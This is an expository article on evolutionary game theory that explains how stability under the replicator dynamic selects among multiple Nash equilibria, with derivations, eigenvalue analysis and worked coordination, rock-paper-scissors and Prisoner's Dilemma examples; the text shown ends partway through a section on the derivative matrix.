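# Local Stability under the Replicator Dynamic as a Way of Choosing among Multiple Equilibria

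## What does it mean to select among equilibria by their stability?

Game theory studies situations in which each person's gain depends on what other people do. Its main tool for prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behavior from which nobody can gain by being the only one to change. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver does better by moving to the left alone. Everyone driving on the left is another. Many games and economic models have two or more equilibria, and Nash's definition gives no reason to expect one over the rest. Economists call the search for such a reason equilibrium selection.

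Local stability gives one possible reason to select one equilibrium over another. Suppose a few members of a large population at an equilibrium change strategy, by accident or as an experiment. The others notice who is doing well and gradually move toward the strategies with higher payoffs. If the population then returns to where it was, the equilibrium is stable, and an observer might plausibly find people there. If the disturbance grows, the equilibrium may still be a Nash equilibrium, but we would not expect it to last. This test requires a rule for how people adjust, and the best-known rule in evolutionary game theory is the replicator dynamic.

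### Games played by a population

The setting is a population game, in which each member of a large population uses one of a finite number of strategies. The population state x lists the share of the population playing each strategy, so x = (0.7, 0.3) means that 70 percent play the first strategy and 30 percent the second. The simplex is the set of all population states, whose shares are nonnegative and sum to one. With two strategies it is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle whose corners are the states where everyone plays the same strategy.

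The payoff function F_i(x) gives what strategy i earns when the population is in state x. In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, William Sandholm (2015) starts with the example of commuters. Each driver picks a route to work, and the delay depends on how many others have picked the same roads. In the simplest population games, members meet in random pairs to play an ordinary two-player game, and the payoff to a strategy is its average payoff across possible opponents.

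In a population game, a state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use has a payoff at least as high as that of every other strategy. A strict equilibrium is a state where everyone plays the same strategy and every deviation has a lower payoff.

One small game will serve as the running example. Members of a population meet in pairs. If both play the first strategy, each earns 1; if both play the second, each earns 2; if they fail to match, each earns 0. Write x_1 for the share playing the first strategy. Someone who plays the first strategy meets a like-minded partner with probability x_1, so F_1 = x_1. Someone who plays the second earns F_2 = 2(1 − x_1). There are three equilibria:

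- Everyone plays the first strategy (x_1 = 1). All earn 1, and a lone deviator would earn 0, so this is a strict equilibrium.
- Everyone plays the second strategy (x_1 = 0). All earn 2, and a lone deviator would again earn 0. This equilibrium is strict too.
- Two thirds play the first strategy and one third the second (x_1 = 2/3). Both strategies then earn exactly 2/3, so nobody has a reason to move.

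The third state is a mixed equilibrium, in which more than one strategy is in use. Its payoff is lower than that of either of the others because people often fail to match.

### Why several equilibria are a problem for prediction

Predicting that play will be at an equilibrium doesn't determine whether people in this game earn 2, 1 or 2/3 each. The players face the same problem, since each has to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, point out that Nash's definition doesn't explain how people who know no game theory find an equilibrium, or which one they should play when there are several. The second question doesn't matter in two-person zero-sum games, because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together. Coordination games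 like the one above have neither property.

For a long time, game theorists tried to choose among equilibria by using stricter definitions, called refinements, that demand more of the players' reasoning. Reinhard Selten's perfection, from 1975, keeps an equilibrium only if each player's strategy is still a best reply under some pattern of small mistakes by everyone. Strategic stability, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986, selects a minimal set of equilibria such that, whatever small mistakes the players are prone to, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set.

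These ideas do little to narrow the choice in the running example, where all three equilibria are perfect. The mixed one easily qualifies because both strategies are already in common use, so forcing each to be played with some small probability leaves the same state an equilibrium. Ken Binmore, in the foreword to Weibull's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995), complained that theorists had proposed so many notions of rationality that almost any Nash equilibrium could be justified by one refinement or another.

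Perfection requires that a player still be willing to play the equilibrium strategy if the others occasionally make mistakes. The dynamic test also considers how people respond once they have seen the resulting payoffs. Suppose mistakes raise the share playing the first strategy from 2/3 to 0.7. The first strategy now earns 0.7 and the second only 0.6, so people will tend to switch to the first. Perfection leaves out this feedback because it doesn't model how players react over time.

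The dynamic test also requires weaker assumptions about the players. Sandholm objects that equilibrium analysis ordinarily assumes people fully understand the game and correctly anticipate one another, which is a demanding assumption when the players are a city's commuters. But the analyst must now specify how people adjust, and Binmore acknowledges in his foreword that details of the adjustment process can have a major effect on which equilibrium emerges.

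### Where the idea came from

Nash sketched a version of this idea in his doctoral thesis. As Weibull recounts, he gave a second interpretation of his equilibrium, in which players are drawn at random from large populations and need not have "full knowledge of the total structure of the game". The sketch went mostly unused for decades, and the idea returned to game theory through biology.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles. In a population made up almost entirely of "Hawks", which always attack, a Hawk averaged −19.5 per contest, while a "Mouse", which runs from danger, averaged +19.5. A few Mouse mutants could therefore spread among Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, roughly, no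 mutant can do better once most of the population has adopted it. (The exact conditions matter mainly for mixed equilibria.) To apply their definition, one compares payoffs in a slightly altered population and infers whether selection will push the mutants out, without using an equation of motion.

Five years later, Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, taking payoffs to be rates of reproduction. If the number of animals using each strategy grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff, then the strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. This was later named the replicator dynamic. Taylor and Jonker also explained plainly why stability should matter: real populations will almost surely be disturbed, so an equilibrium is of interest only if the system returns to it afterwards.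 They mentioned in passing that the same process might come about because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well.

Economists took up the approach toward the end of the 1980s. According to Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, they used it to give Nash equilibrium a foundation that did not require implausibly strong reasoning by the players, and to choose among equilibria where there were several. Friedman (1991) defended the second use in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, arguing that even an economist who cares only about long-run outcomes gains from a dynamic model, because it separates stable equilibria from unstable ones and shows which equilibria different starting points lead to. He also warned that learning and imitation, which matter more to economists than genes do, can follow many different laws.

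Economists at first kept the biologists' interpretation, in which each creature is born to play one strategy. During the 1990s several economists, including Weibull, showed that the replicator dynamic also describes people who imitate one another. In 2010 Sandholm published *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, a book that set out the theory and its mathematics together. In the article *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, Sandholm (2010) proved that one condition on payoffs is enough for stability under several quite different families of adjustment rule. He explained that local results are worth having because conditions that guarantee convergence from every starting point are so demanding that a typical game with many strategies meets none of them, whereas a local condition restricts payoffs only near the equilibrium.

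### From imitation to the replicator dynamic

In the imitation story, members of the population need to know little. Sandholm names two assumptions behind models of this kind, inertia and myopia. Inertia means that people reconsider their strategy only now and then. Myopia means that when they do reconsider, they respond to current conditions without forecasting. Each assumption makes the other more reasonable. For example, if everyone changes slowly, what works today will probably work for a while, so people have less need to forecast.

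When a member of the population gets a chance to revise his strategy, he meets another member at random and compares payoffs. He keeps his own strategy unless the other member earns more, in which case he copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

Now count the traffic between two strategies, i and j, over a short stretch of time dt. People who play i make up a share x_i of the population, and one of them who revises meets a j player with probability x_j. The share of the population that moves from i to j is therefore

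x_i x_j · max{0, F_j − F_i} dt,

and the share that moves the other way, from j to i, is

x_j x_i · max{0, F_i − F_j} dt.

At most one of these flows differs from zero, because people only ever copy upward. Whichever it is, the net flow into strategy i comes to x_i x_j (F_i − F_j) dt, which is positive if i pays more and negative if j does. Adding up over all strategies j gives

dx_i/dt = x_i · Σ_j x_j (F_i − F_j).

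Since the shares x_j sum to one, the terms in F_i add up to F_i itself, and what remains is the average payoff, F̄ = Σ_j x_j F_j. So

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄).

This is the replicator dynamic. Each strategy's share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its excess payoff, F_i − F̄. The term F̄ arises from random meetings in which each person compares two payoffs, without anyone computing the average.

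The factor of proportionality affects only the speed. In the running example the largest possible gap is 2 (when everyone plays the second strategy and someone tries the first), so we can assume that people copy with a probability equal to half the gap and revise, on average, twice per unit of time. Other models of imitation also lead to the replicator dynamic. In one that Weibull describes, people copy the first person they meet regardless of that person's payoff, but those who earn less reconsider more often. If the frequency of reconsidering falls linearly with payoff, this model gives the replicator dynamic, up to a change of speed.

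The equation approximates a real population, which has a finite number of members and changes in small random jumps. Sandholm's 2015 chapter cites a 1970 theorem by Thomas Kurtz showing that, over any fixed span of time, a large enough population will, with probability close to one, stay as near as one likes to the path given by the equation. The theorem does not extend to an infinite horizon, where rare runs of chance can carry a population almost anywhere. Roca and colleagues add that the derivation assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

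### Rest points and the two grades of stability

For the running example, the excess payoff of the first strategy is F_1 − F̄ = (1 − x_1)(F_1 − F_2), and F_1 − F_2 = x_1 − 2(1 − x_1) = 3x_1 − 2. The replicator dynamic therefore becomes

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(3x_1 − 2).

Since x_2 = 1 − x_1, this one equation describes everything. A few values show how it behaves around the mixed equilibrium.

| Share playing the first strategy | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second | Average payoff | dx_1/dt |
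| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.048 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | +0.063 |

Under the dynamic, a population at a rest point stays there unless something disturbs it. The right-hand side of the equation is zero at x_1 = 0, x_1 = 2/3 and x_1 = 1, so the three equilibria are the three rest points.

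Under the replicator dynamic, any state in which everyone plays the same strategy is a rest point, whether or not it is an equilibrium, because there is no other strategy to copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Sandholm uses, two cooperators earn 2 each, a defector against a cooperator earns 3, and two defectors earn 1 each. A population of cooperators is at rest, but if a few defectors enter, they earn nearly 3 while the others earn about 2, so the defectors' share at first grows at a rate of about 100 percent per unit of time. Weibull gives the general result, due to Immanuel Bomze, that at any rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more, and its share grows once a few players adopt it. Every stable state is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so stability can be used to choose among equilibria.

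A rest point is Lyapunov stable if populations that start close enough to it stay close to it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, nearby populations converge to it. Most people mean asymptotic stability when they say that an equilibrium survives a disturbance. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where wins and losses are equal in size, the replicator dynamic makes the population cycle around the state in which each strategy has a third of the players. That state is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because a population that starts nearby stays nearby without converging to it. Weibull considers Lyapunov stability a poor basis for prediction, because nothing returns the population to the equilibrium after a shock, and a series of small shocks can move it to where the dynamic leads it far away.

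Convergence without Lyapunov stability is not enough either. Weibull gives a game with three strategies in which every path that starts with all three in use ends with everyone on the first. But a small group playing the third strategy grows at first, and players of the second strategy then grow at its expense before the first strategy recovers. Some paths that begin right beside the final state travel almost to the opposite corner of the triangle of population states before they return. It would be odd to say that such a state withstands small disturbances, and asymptotic stability excludes it by requiring both properties.

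In the coordination game, the share playing the first strategy falls to 0 if it starts below 2/3 and rises to 1 if it starts above 2/3. Both strict equilibria are therefore asymptotically stable, and the mixed equilibrium is not stable in either sense. Solving the equation shows that the share takes about 6.6 units of time to rise from 0.7 to 0.99, and about 4.6 to fall from 0.6 to 0.01. Two populations that differ by a tenth of their members can therefore end up with opposite conventions.

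The stability test removes the equilibrium that the refinements could not, leaving two. Both are locally stable, so choosing between the one in which everyone earns 1 and the one in which everyone earns 2 takes further tools. Local stability also does not determine how large a disturbance an equilibrium can withstand, but here the replicator equation does. A population in which everyone plays the first strategy recovers if fewer than a third of its members switch to the second, and moves to the other equilibrium if more than a third do.

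## Why are payoffs compared with the average, and what keeps the population shares summing to one?

Population shares can't be negative and must always add up to one. The imitation story guarantees both, because everyone who leaves one strategy arrives at another. The replicator equation keeps the total at one by subtracting the average payoff from each strategy's payoff. The equation is also defined for numbers that don't add up to one, and an analyst who forgets this when testing stability can call a stable equilibrium unstable.

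### The zero-average condition

Take any rule of the form dx_i/dt = x_i G_i(x), where G_i(x) is the percentage growth rate of strategy i when the population is in state x. Solving for a single share gives

x_i(t) = x_i(0) · exp(∫₀ᵗ G_i(x(τ)) dτ).

The exponential is always positive, so whatever the growth rates are, a share that starts positive stays positive and a share that starts at zero stays at zero.

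Now write s for the sum of the shares. Adding up the equations gives

ds/dt = Σ_i x_i G_i(x).

On the simplex, the right-hand side is the average of the strategies' growth rates, weighted by their shares. The rule keeps populations on the simplex exactly when this average is zero at every state there. If the average differs from zero at some state, the shares of a population that starts at that state add up to more or less than one a moment later. Sandholm makes this condition part of his definition of an imitative dynamic, a rule in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates.

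Growth rates equal to the payoffs themselves do not meet the condition. In the coordination game, when half the population plays each strategy, the payoffs are 0.5 and 1. The two shares would grow by 0.25 and 0.5 per unit of time, and their sum would rise by 0.75. Subtracting the highest payoff from both growth rates would make the sum fall by 0.25. To find what does work, subtract some common amount k from every payoff. The average growth rate is then

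Σ_i x_i (F_i − k) = F̄ − k,

which is zero only if k is the average payoff F̄. With k = 0.75, the first share falls by 0.125 per unit of time and the second rises by 0.125.

Gains and losses in population share also cancel in the imitation model in which people who earn less reconsider their strategy more often. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, a draft of his 2010 book, writes a(F_i) for the rate at which players of strategy i abandon it. The growth rate of strategy i is Σ_k x_k a(F_k) − a(F_i), the average abandonment rate minus the strategy's own.

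### What the equation does away from the simplex

A list such as (0.55, 0.55) does not describe a population, since 110 percent of people cannot be playing something. But in a game of random matching, the payoff formulas still produce numbers for it. If A is the matrix of payoffs, the formula F_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j works for any list x, and so does F̄ = Σ_i x_i F_i. The replicator equation then gives

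ds/dt = Σ_i x_i F_i − F̄ Σ_i x_i = F̄ − F̄s = (1 − s) F̄.

If the population shares sum to s = 1, the sum stays at 1. If s is slightly different from 1, the gap 1 − s changes at the proportional rate −F̄, where F̄ is the average payoff. If F̄ is positive, the gap shrinks, so the simplex attracts nearby points. If F̄ is zero, the gap stays the same and the simplex is neutral. If F̄ is negative, the gap grows and the simplex repels nearby points.

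In the coordination game, the list (0.55, 0.55) has payoffs 0.55 and 1.1 and an average of 0.9075, so its sum falls from 1.1 toward 1 at a rate of about 0.09. After subtracting 2 from every entry of the payoff matrix, the same list has an average of −1.5125, and its sum rises away from 1 at a rate of about 0.15. The subtraction doesn't change the differences between payoffs, so nobody in the game would behave differently.

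If every entry of the payoff matrix is positive, the simplex attracts every nonnegative starting point except the one where all entries of x are zero. To prove this, let m > 0 be the smallest entry of the matrix. Then

F̄ = Σ_i Σ_j x_i a_ij x_j ≥ m Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j = m s².

If the sum starts above 1, it falls but cannot cross 1, so s² ≥ 1 and F̄ is at least m. If it starts at a value s(0) between 0 and 1, it rises, so F̄ is always at least m s(0)². In both cases F̄ stays above a fixed positive number c, and the gap satisfies

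|1 − s(t)| ≤ |1 − s(0)| · e^(−ct).

The sum therefore converges to 1 exponentially, unless every share starts at zero and so cannot grow. Even when the sum converges, the individual shares may cycle or converge to any of several equilibria.

The proof needs the matrix entries to be positive only to obtain F̄ ≥ m s². The coordination game has zeros in its matrix, but its average payoff is x_1² + 2x_2², which is at least (2/3)s², so the same conclusion holds.

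The definition of the average payoff off the simplex is a convention. One could instead divide by the sum of the shares, s, and subtract Σ_i x_i F_i / s. This makes no difference on the simplex, where s = 1, but elsewhere the sum would never change, so the simplex would neither attract nor repel nearby points in any game. Any attraction or repulsion under the original definition therefore comes from the formula and does not reflect how the population behaves.

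### The transverse eigenvalue

The usual way to test an equilibrium for stability is to approximate the dynamic near it by a linear one and compute the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which a small displacement in a particular direction grows, if it is positive, or shrinks, if it is negative. If an eigenvalue is complex, the displacement spirals and the real part is the rate. With n strategies there are n eigenvalues, but only n − 1 of them belong to tangent directions, which are changes in the shares that sum to zero.

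The remaining one is the transverse eigenvalue, for movement off the simplex. Its value follows from the equation for the sum. Near an equilibrium x*, the average payoff is close to its equilibrium value F̄(x*), so

d(s − 1)/dt ≈ −F̄(x*) · (s − 1).

The transverse eigenvalue is minus the average payoff at the equilibrium. In a matching game one can also see this from a single path. Start at the list r·x*, which is the equilibrium with every share multiplied by r. All payoffs are then r times their equilibrium values, the average is r² times its equilibrium value, and the equation reduces to

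dr/dt = r²(1 − r) F̄(x*).

The list moves along a straight line through the origin, toward x* if F̄(x*) is positive and away from it if F̄(x*) is negative.

Adding a constant b to every payoff raises F̄ by b, so it lowers the transverse eigenvalue by b. The excess payoffs on the simplex and the other n − 1 eigenvalues do not change. The table shows the three equilibria of the coordination game before and after subtracting 2 from every payoff.

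| Equilibrium | Eigenvalue within the simplex | Transverse eigenvalue, original payoffs | Transverse eigenvalue after subtracting 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone plays the first strategy | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Everyone plays the second strategy | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two thirds play the first | +2/3 | −2/3 | +4/3 |

The first two equilibria are strict, and populations near them converge to them in both versions of the game. A test that required both eigenvalues to be negative after the subtraction would reject the first equilibrium, because one of its eigenvalues is +1. The test would be inconclusive at the second equilibrium, where one eigenvalue is zero. After the subtraction, every list of the form (0, r) is a rest point, so an error in the sum neither grows nor shrinks when only the second strategy is in use.

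A negative transverse eigenvalue can also be mistaken for a sign of stability. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, describes the hypercycle game, in which each of n strategies earns 1 against the strategy before it in a circle and 0 against all others. When all strategies are equally common, the average payoff is 1/n and the transverse eigenvalue is −1/n. This eigenvalue is negative for every n, but the equilibrium is stable with up to three strategies and unstable with five or more. Sandholm notes that the eigenvalue "has no bearing on the stability analysis".

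Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that adding a different constant to each column of the payoff matrix does not affect the dynamic on the simplex. Each column contains what the strategies earn against one opponent, so adding a constant to it changes all their payoffs against that opponent equally. In the coordination game, adding 3 to the first column changes the transverse eigenvalue from −1 to −4 where everyone plays the first strategy, and leaves it at −2 where everyone plays the second. The transverse eigenvalue at any strict equilibrium can therefore be given any value by choosing the constants.

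Hofbauer and Sigmund also use the phrase "transversal eigenvalue", but they mean the excess payoff of an unused strategy, which does matter for stability. It is the rate at which that strategy's share grows when a few players adopt it. Such a change keeps the population on the simplex.

In a computer simulation, rounding errors can grow along the extra direction. With the lowered payoffs, an error in the sum of the shares grows exponentially near the first equilibrium at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 0.01 after about 32 units. Adding a constant to make all payoffs positive prevents this, as does dividing the shares by their sum at every step.

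### Stability in the larger space

If the simplex attracts nearby points and an equilibrium attracts nearby states on the simplex, one would expect the equilibrium to attract nearby points off the simplex too. This needs a proof, because a path that starts off the simplex approaches it without reaching it in finite time, so the dynamics on the simplex do not directly determine where the path goes.

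The transitivity theorem, which Sandholm takes from Charles Conley's work on dynamical systems, covers this case. It concerns three closed and bounded sets, with C inside B and B inside A, and a dynamic that keeps paths inside A. Suppose that B is asymptotically stable in A, and that any path now in B has always been in B. If C is asymptotically stable when only paths in B are considered, then C is also asymptotically stable in A.

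Let A be the nonnegative lists whose sum is between 1/2 and 3/2, B the simplex, and C the equilibrium. If all payoffs are positive, the sum moves toward 1, so paths stay in A and the simplex is asymptotically stable. A path on the simplex has always been there, because the sum cannot reach exactly 1 from any other value in finite time. The theorem then implies that an equilibrium that is asymptotically stable among population states is also asymptotically stable among all nearby lists. The converse holds because the population states are some of those lists.

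When payoffs are positive, an analyst can therefore work in the larger space and reach the correct conclusion. This method is available for every matching game, because adding a constant can always make the payoffs positive. If the average payoff at the equilibrium is negative, the theorem doesn't apply, and the equilibrium is unstable in the larger space even if it is strict.

### Models in which the total can change

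The shares sum to one because they are fractions of the whole population, even though the number of individuals may change. In Taylor and Jonker's model, payoffs are rates of reproduction, so the total number of animals grows at the average rate F̄. The average payoff in the replicator dynamic is therefore the growth rate of the whole population. *Density games* gives another interpretation, in which the population size stays constant because the death rate varies. Everyone faces the same death rate, equal to the average payoff, which cancels the growth.

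In these models payoffs depend only on the shares, so the total has no influence on them. Things are different if payoffs depend on how many individuals there are. In models of free entry, firms enter an industry when profits are positive and leave when they are negative, and a simple equation for this is

dx_i/dt = x_i F_i(x),

where x_i is now the number of firms of type i and F_i is the profit of each. Nothing is subtracted. At a rest point every type that is present makes zero profit, so adding a constant to all payoffs, such as a subsidy to every firm, moves the equilibrium itself.

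A made-up example with restaurants and theatres shows why the extra direction matters here. Measure the numbers in hundreds, and let

F_1 = −1 − x_1 + 2x_2 and F_2 = −1 − x_2 + 2x_1.

Each business has a fixed cost of 1, loses customers to others of its own type, and gains customers from the other type. With a hundred of each, all profits are zero. If the total number of businesses were fixed at two hundred, this equilibrium would be stable. With 110 restaurants and 90 theatres, each restaurant would lose 0.3 and each theatre would make a profit of 0.3, so businesses would switch back. But with 110 of each, every business makes a profit of 0.1, more businesses enter, and profits rise further. With 90 of each, every business makes a loss, and businesses leave until none remain. The equilibrium is therefore unstable under free entry, because the number of businesses can change as well as the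 mix.

One can still study this system on a simplex by adding a third strategy. The equations above are a case of the Lotka–Volterra equation, the standard model of competing species in ecology. Josef Hofbauer proved that a Lotka–Volterra system with n − 1 species has the same paths as a replicator dynamic with n strategies, though the speed along them may differ. In this example, the third strategy's share is 1/(1 + x_1 + x_2), so it is small when there are many businesses. At the equilibrium, each strategy has a third of the population. Growth in the total number of businesses becomes a movement away from the third strategy. This is a tangent direction with an eigenvalue of +1/3, so the usual test correctly finds the equilibrium unstable. The transverse eigenvalue of the three-strategy game is 0 and, as before, irrelevant.

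### Discrete time, where the level of payoffs matters

The replicator dynamic assumes that the population changes continuously. Many animals breed once a season, and for them it is more natural to count generations. Suppose that each individual of type i leaves C + F_i offspring, where C is a background fitness that does not depend on the game. The share of type i in the next generation is then

x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) · (C + F_i) / (C + F̄).

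This is the discrete-time replicator dynamic. The shares still sum to one, because the numerators add up to C + F̄, so division now does the work that subtraction did. The change in a share from one generation to the next is

x_i(t + 1) − x_i(t) = x_i (F_i − F̄) / (C + F̄),

which is the right-hand side of the continuous dynamic multiplied by a step size h = 1/(C + F̄). Adding a constant to all payoffs has the same effect as raising C, and it shortens the step. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, derive the same equation from numbers of offspring, with the time between generations in place of 1/C. As that time goes to zero, the equation becomes the continuous replicator dynamic.

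Rock-paper-scissors is a game in which the length of the step decides whether an equilibrium is stable. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Let a win pay w, a loss cost l, and a tie pay 0. The payoffs are

- F_R = w x_S − l x_P for rock,
- F_P = w x_R − l x_S for paper,
- F_S = w x_P − l x_R for scissors.

The only Nash equilibrium is the centre of the simplex, where each strategy has a third of the population. The average payoff is (w − l)(x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R), which comes to (w − l)/3 at the centre. In continuous time the two eigenvalues for tangent directions are

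λ = −(w − l)/6 ± i(w + l)/(2√3).

Because of the imaginary part, the population circles the centre. It spirals inward if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, spirals outward if a win adds less, and follows closed loops if the two are equal. *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* finds the same boundary with the amount a loss subtracts fixed at 1.

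In continuous time, the sign of the average payoff at the centre indicates whether the centre is stable only once the payoff for a tie is fixed. When ties pay 0, the average is positive exactly when the centre is stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem of the mathematician Christopher Zeeman by which this is true even of versions of the game where the wins and losses differ from one strategy to another. Adding 5 to every payoff, including the payoff for a tie, would raise the average at the centre by 5 and leave the centre's stability unchanged.

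In discrete time, a small displacement from the centre is multiplied by 1 + hλ in each generation, and the centre is stable if the absolute value of this number is less than 1. For a win of 2 and a loss of 1, λ = −1/6 ± i√3/2, the average payoff at the centre is 1/3, and

|1 + hλ|² = 1 − h/3 + 7h²/9, with h = 1/(C + 1/3).

With C = 1, the step h is 0.75 and the absolute value is about 1.09, so a small displacement grows by 9 percent per generation and the centre is unstable. With C = 3, the step is 0.3 and the absolute value is about 0.985, so the displacement shrinks by 1.5 percent per generation and the centre is stable.

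The same thing happens some distance from the centre. The table follows one generation from a state in which rock is too common.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.0816 |
| Next generation, C = 1 | 0.391 | 0.338 | 0.271 | 0.0853 |
| Next generation, C = 3 | 0.396 | 0.315 | 0.288 | 0.0796 |

Under the continuous dynamic, the population would follow a curve that turns slowly toward the centre. In discrete time, it moves in a straight line in the curve's initial direction, and a long enough step takes it outside the curve and further from the centre. For general payoffs with w > l, the centre is stable if the background fitness C exceeds wl/(w − l), which is 2 in this example. This threshold grows without limit as the win and the loss become more nearly equal, and when they are equal no value of C is enough.

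The instability does not always drive the population to the edge of the simplex. Hofbauer and Sigmund show a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal payoffs and a background fitness of 13 in which the population ends up circling a closed loop forever. They also note that raising the background fitness curbs such behavior.

The level of payoffs matters here because payoffs are numbers of offspring, and a game influences evolution less if most offspring are due to other causes. When people imitate one another, only the differences between payoffs matter, even in discrete time. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study a version of the imitation model from the previous section in which the population changes in jumps of size δ, so that x_i(t + δ) = x_i + δ x_i (F_i − F̄). Adding a constant to all payoffs does not change this equation, but the size of the jumps affects stability. In rock-paper-scissors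 with a win of 2 and a loss of 1, the centre is stable only if δ is below 3/7.

Long steps can destabilize an equilibrium even with two strategies. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three discrete models in a game that rewards choosing the less common strategy. In this game, the continuous replicator dynamic converges to a mixed equilibrium from every state in which both strategies are in use. The offspring model also converges at any step length, because a higher average payoff in the denominator shortens each move. In the imitation model, when the equilibrium share is 0.45 and the two rewards for choosing the less common strategy add up to 1, the equilibrium becomes unstable once the step length δ passes about 8.1. At δ = 12.5 the population can repeat a cycle of three states, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that long enough steps lead to chaos. The third model, a learning rule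 known as exponential weights, becomes unstable at the same point, but a cycle of three states appears only at a step length of about 55.5.

These steps are very long. With rewards of this size, a δ of 8.1 lets much of the population switch strategies before anyone sees how payoffs have changed. If only a few people revise at a time, as the inertia assumption requires, all three models behave like the continuous dynamic near this equilibrium. The result for rock-paper-scissors is harder to dismiss. A background fitness of 1 is the smallest that prevents negative numbers of offspring when a loss lowers fitness by 1, and such a population could exist if the game has a large effect on reproduction. For species with separate generations and strong selection, the stability of an equilibrium can therefore depend on the level of payoffs, which doesn't affect stability in continuous time.

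## How is the stability of a given equilibrium worked out?

Under the continuous replicator dynamic, eigenvalues computed from the payoffs usually determine whether an equilibrium is stable. A researcher first lists the rest points and discards those that are not Nash equilibria. At each remaining equilibrium, the researcher linearizes the dynamic and finds the eigenvalues for directions tangent to the state space. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if all of these eigenvalues have negative real parts, and unstable if any has a positive real part. If the largest real part is zero, the eigenvalues don't determine stability, and the researcher needs a separate argument.

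### Discarding rest points that are not equilibria

One can find the rest points by checking each group of strategies for shares at which all its members earn the same payoff. A population that uses only one strategy is always at a rest point. Every Nash equilibrium is also a rest point, because each strategy in use at an equilibrium earns the average payoff and so has a growth rate of zero.

Suppose that a state x̂ on the list is not a Nash equilibrium, so that some unused strategy i would earn more than the average. Call the difference 2k. Payoffs change continuously with the population state, so at all states close enough to x̂, strategy i still earns at least k more than the average. As long as the population stays among those states, the share of strategy i grows at a percentage rate of at least k:

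x_i(t) ≥ x_i(0) · e^(kt).

The right-hand side eventually exceeds one, however small the initial share is, but a share can't exceed one. The population must therefore leave the neighborhood of x̂, so x̂ is not Lyapunov stable. A population in which some people play strategy i can't converge to x̂ either, because the share of i would have to fall to zero, but it rises near x̂. The same proof works for every imitative dynamic, with that dynamic's growth rates in place of excess payoffs.

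Carvalho's lecture slides, *Local Stability*, illustrate the result with ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors. If everyone plays rock and a few people then switch to paper and scissors, the population moves along a closed loop that takes it far from the all-rock state. That state is unstable even though the population keeps returning near it.

A population can take a long time to leave an unstable rest point, as Sandholm points out, because the dynamic moves slowly near any rest point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first defectors in a population of cooperators have an excess payoff of about 1. If they start as one player in a million, their share takes about 9 units of time to reach 1 percent. Someone who watched for only 5 units would see almost no change.

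### The derivative matrix

Let x be a Nash equilibrium, and suppose that a disturbance moves the population to x + z, where z is a list of small changes that sum to zero. The linearized dynamic describes how z changes over time. Deriving it requires the derivative of the right-hand side of the replicator equation, V_i = x_i(F_i − F̄), with respect to each share x_j.

Write D_ij for the rate at which the payoff to strategy i changes as x_j rises. In a matching game this is just the entry a_ij of the payoff matrix. The average payoff changes for two reasons when x_j rises: more people earn F_j, and everyone's payoffs shift. Its derivative is therefore F_j + Σ_k x_k D_kj, and the product rule gives

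∂V_i/∂x_j = x_i (D_ij − F_j − Σ_k x_k D_kj), plus F_i − F̄ if i = j.

Now multiply this matrix by the disturbance z. Let ΔF_i = Σ_j D_ij z_j be the change that the disturbance causes in the payoff to strategy i. Then

dz_i/dt = (F_i − F̄) z_i + x_i (ΔF_i − Σ_k x_k ΔF_k − Σ_j F_j z_j).

The formula becomes simpler once one separates the strategies in use from the unused ones. If i is unused, then x_i = 0 and only the first term remains:

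dz_i/dt = (F_i − F̄) z_i.

If i is in use, the first term vanishes instead. If the disturbance also involves only strategies in use, the last sum vanishes too, because all those strategies earn the same and the changes z_j sum to zero. What remains is

dz_i/dt = x_i (ΔF_i − Σ_k x_k ΔF_k).

A strategy in use gains share if the disturbance raises its payoff by more than the average increase among strategies in use.

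With the strategies in use listed first, the derivative matrix has the following block form.

| | Change in a strategy in use | Change in an unused strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on strategies in use | A full block | A full block |
| Effect on unused strategies | 0 | The strategy's own excess payoff on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |

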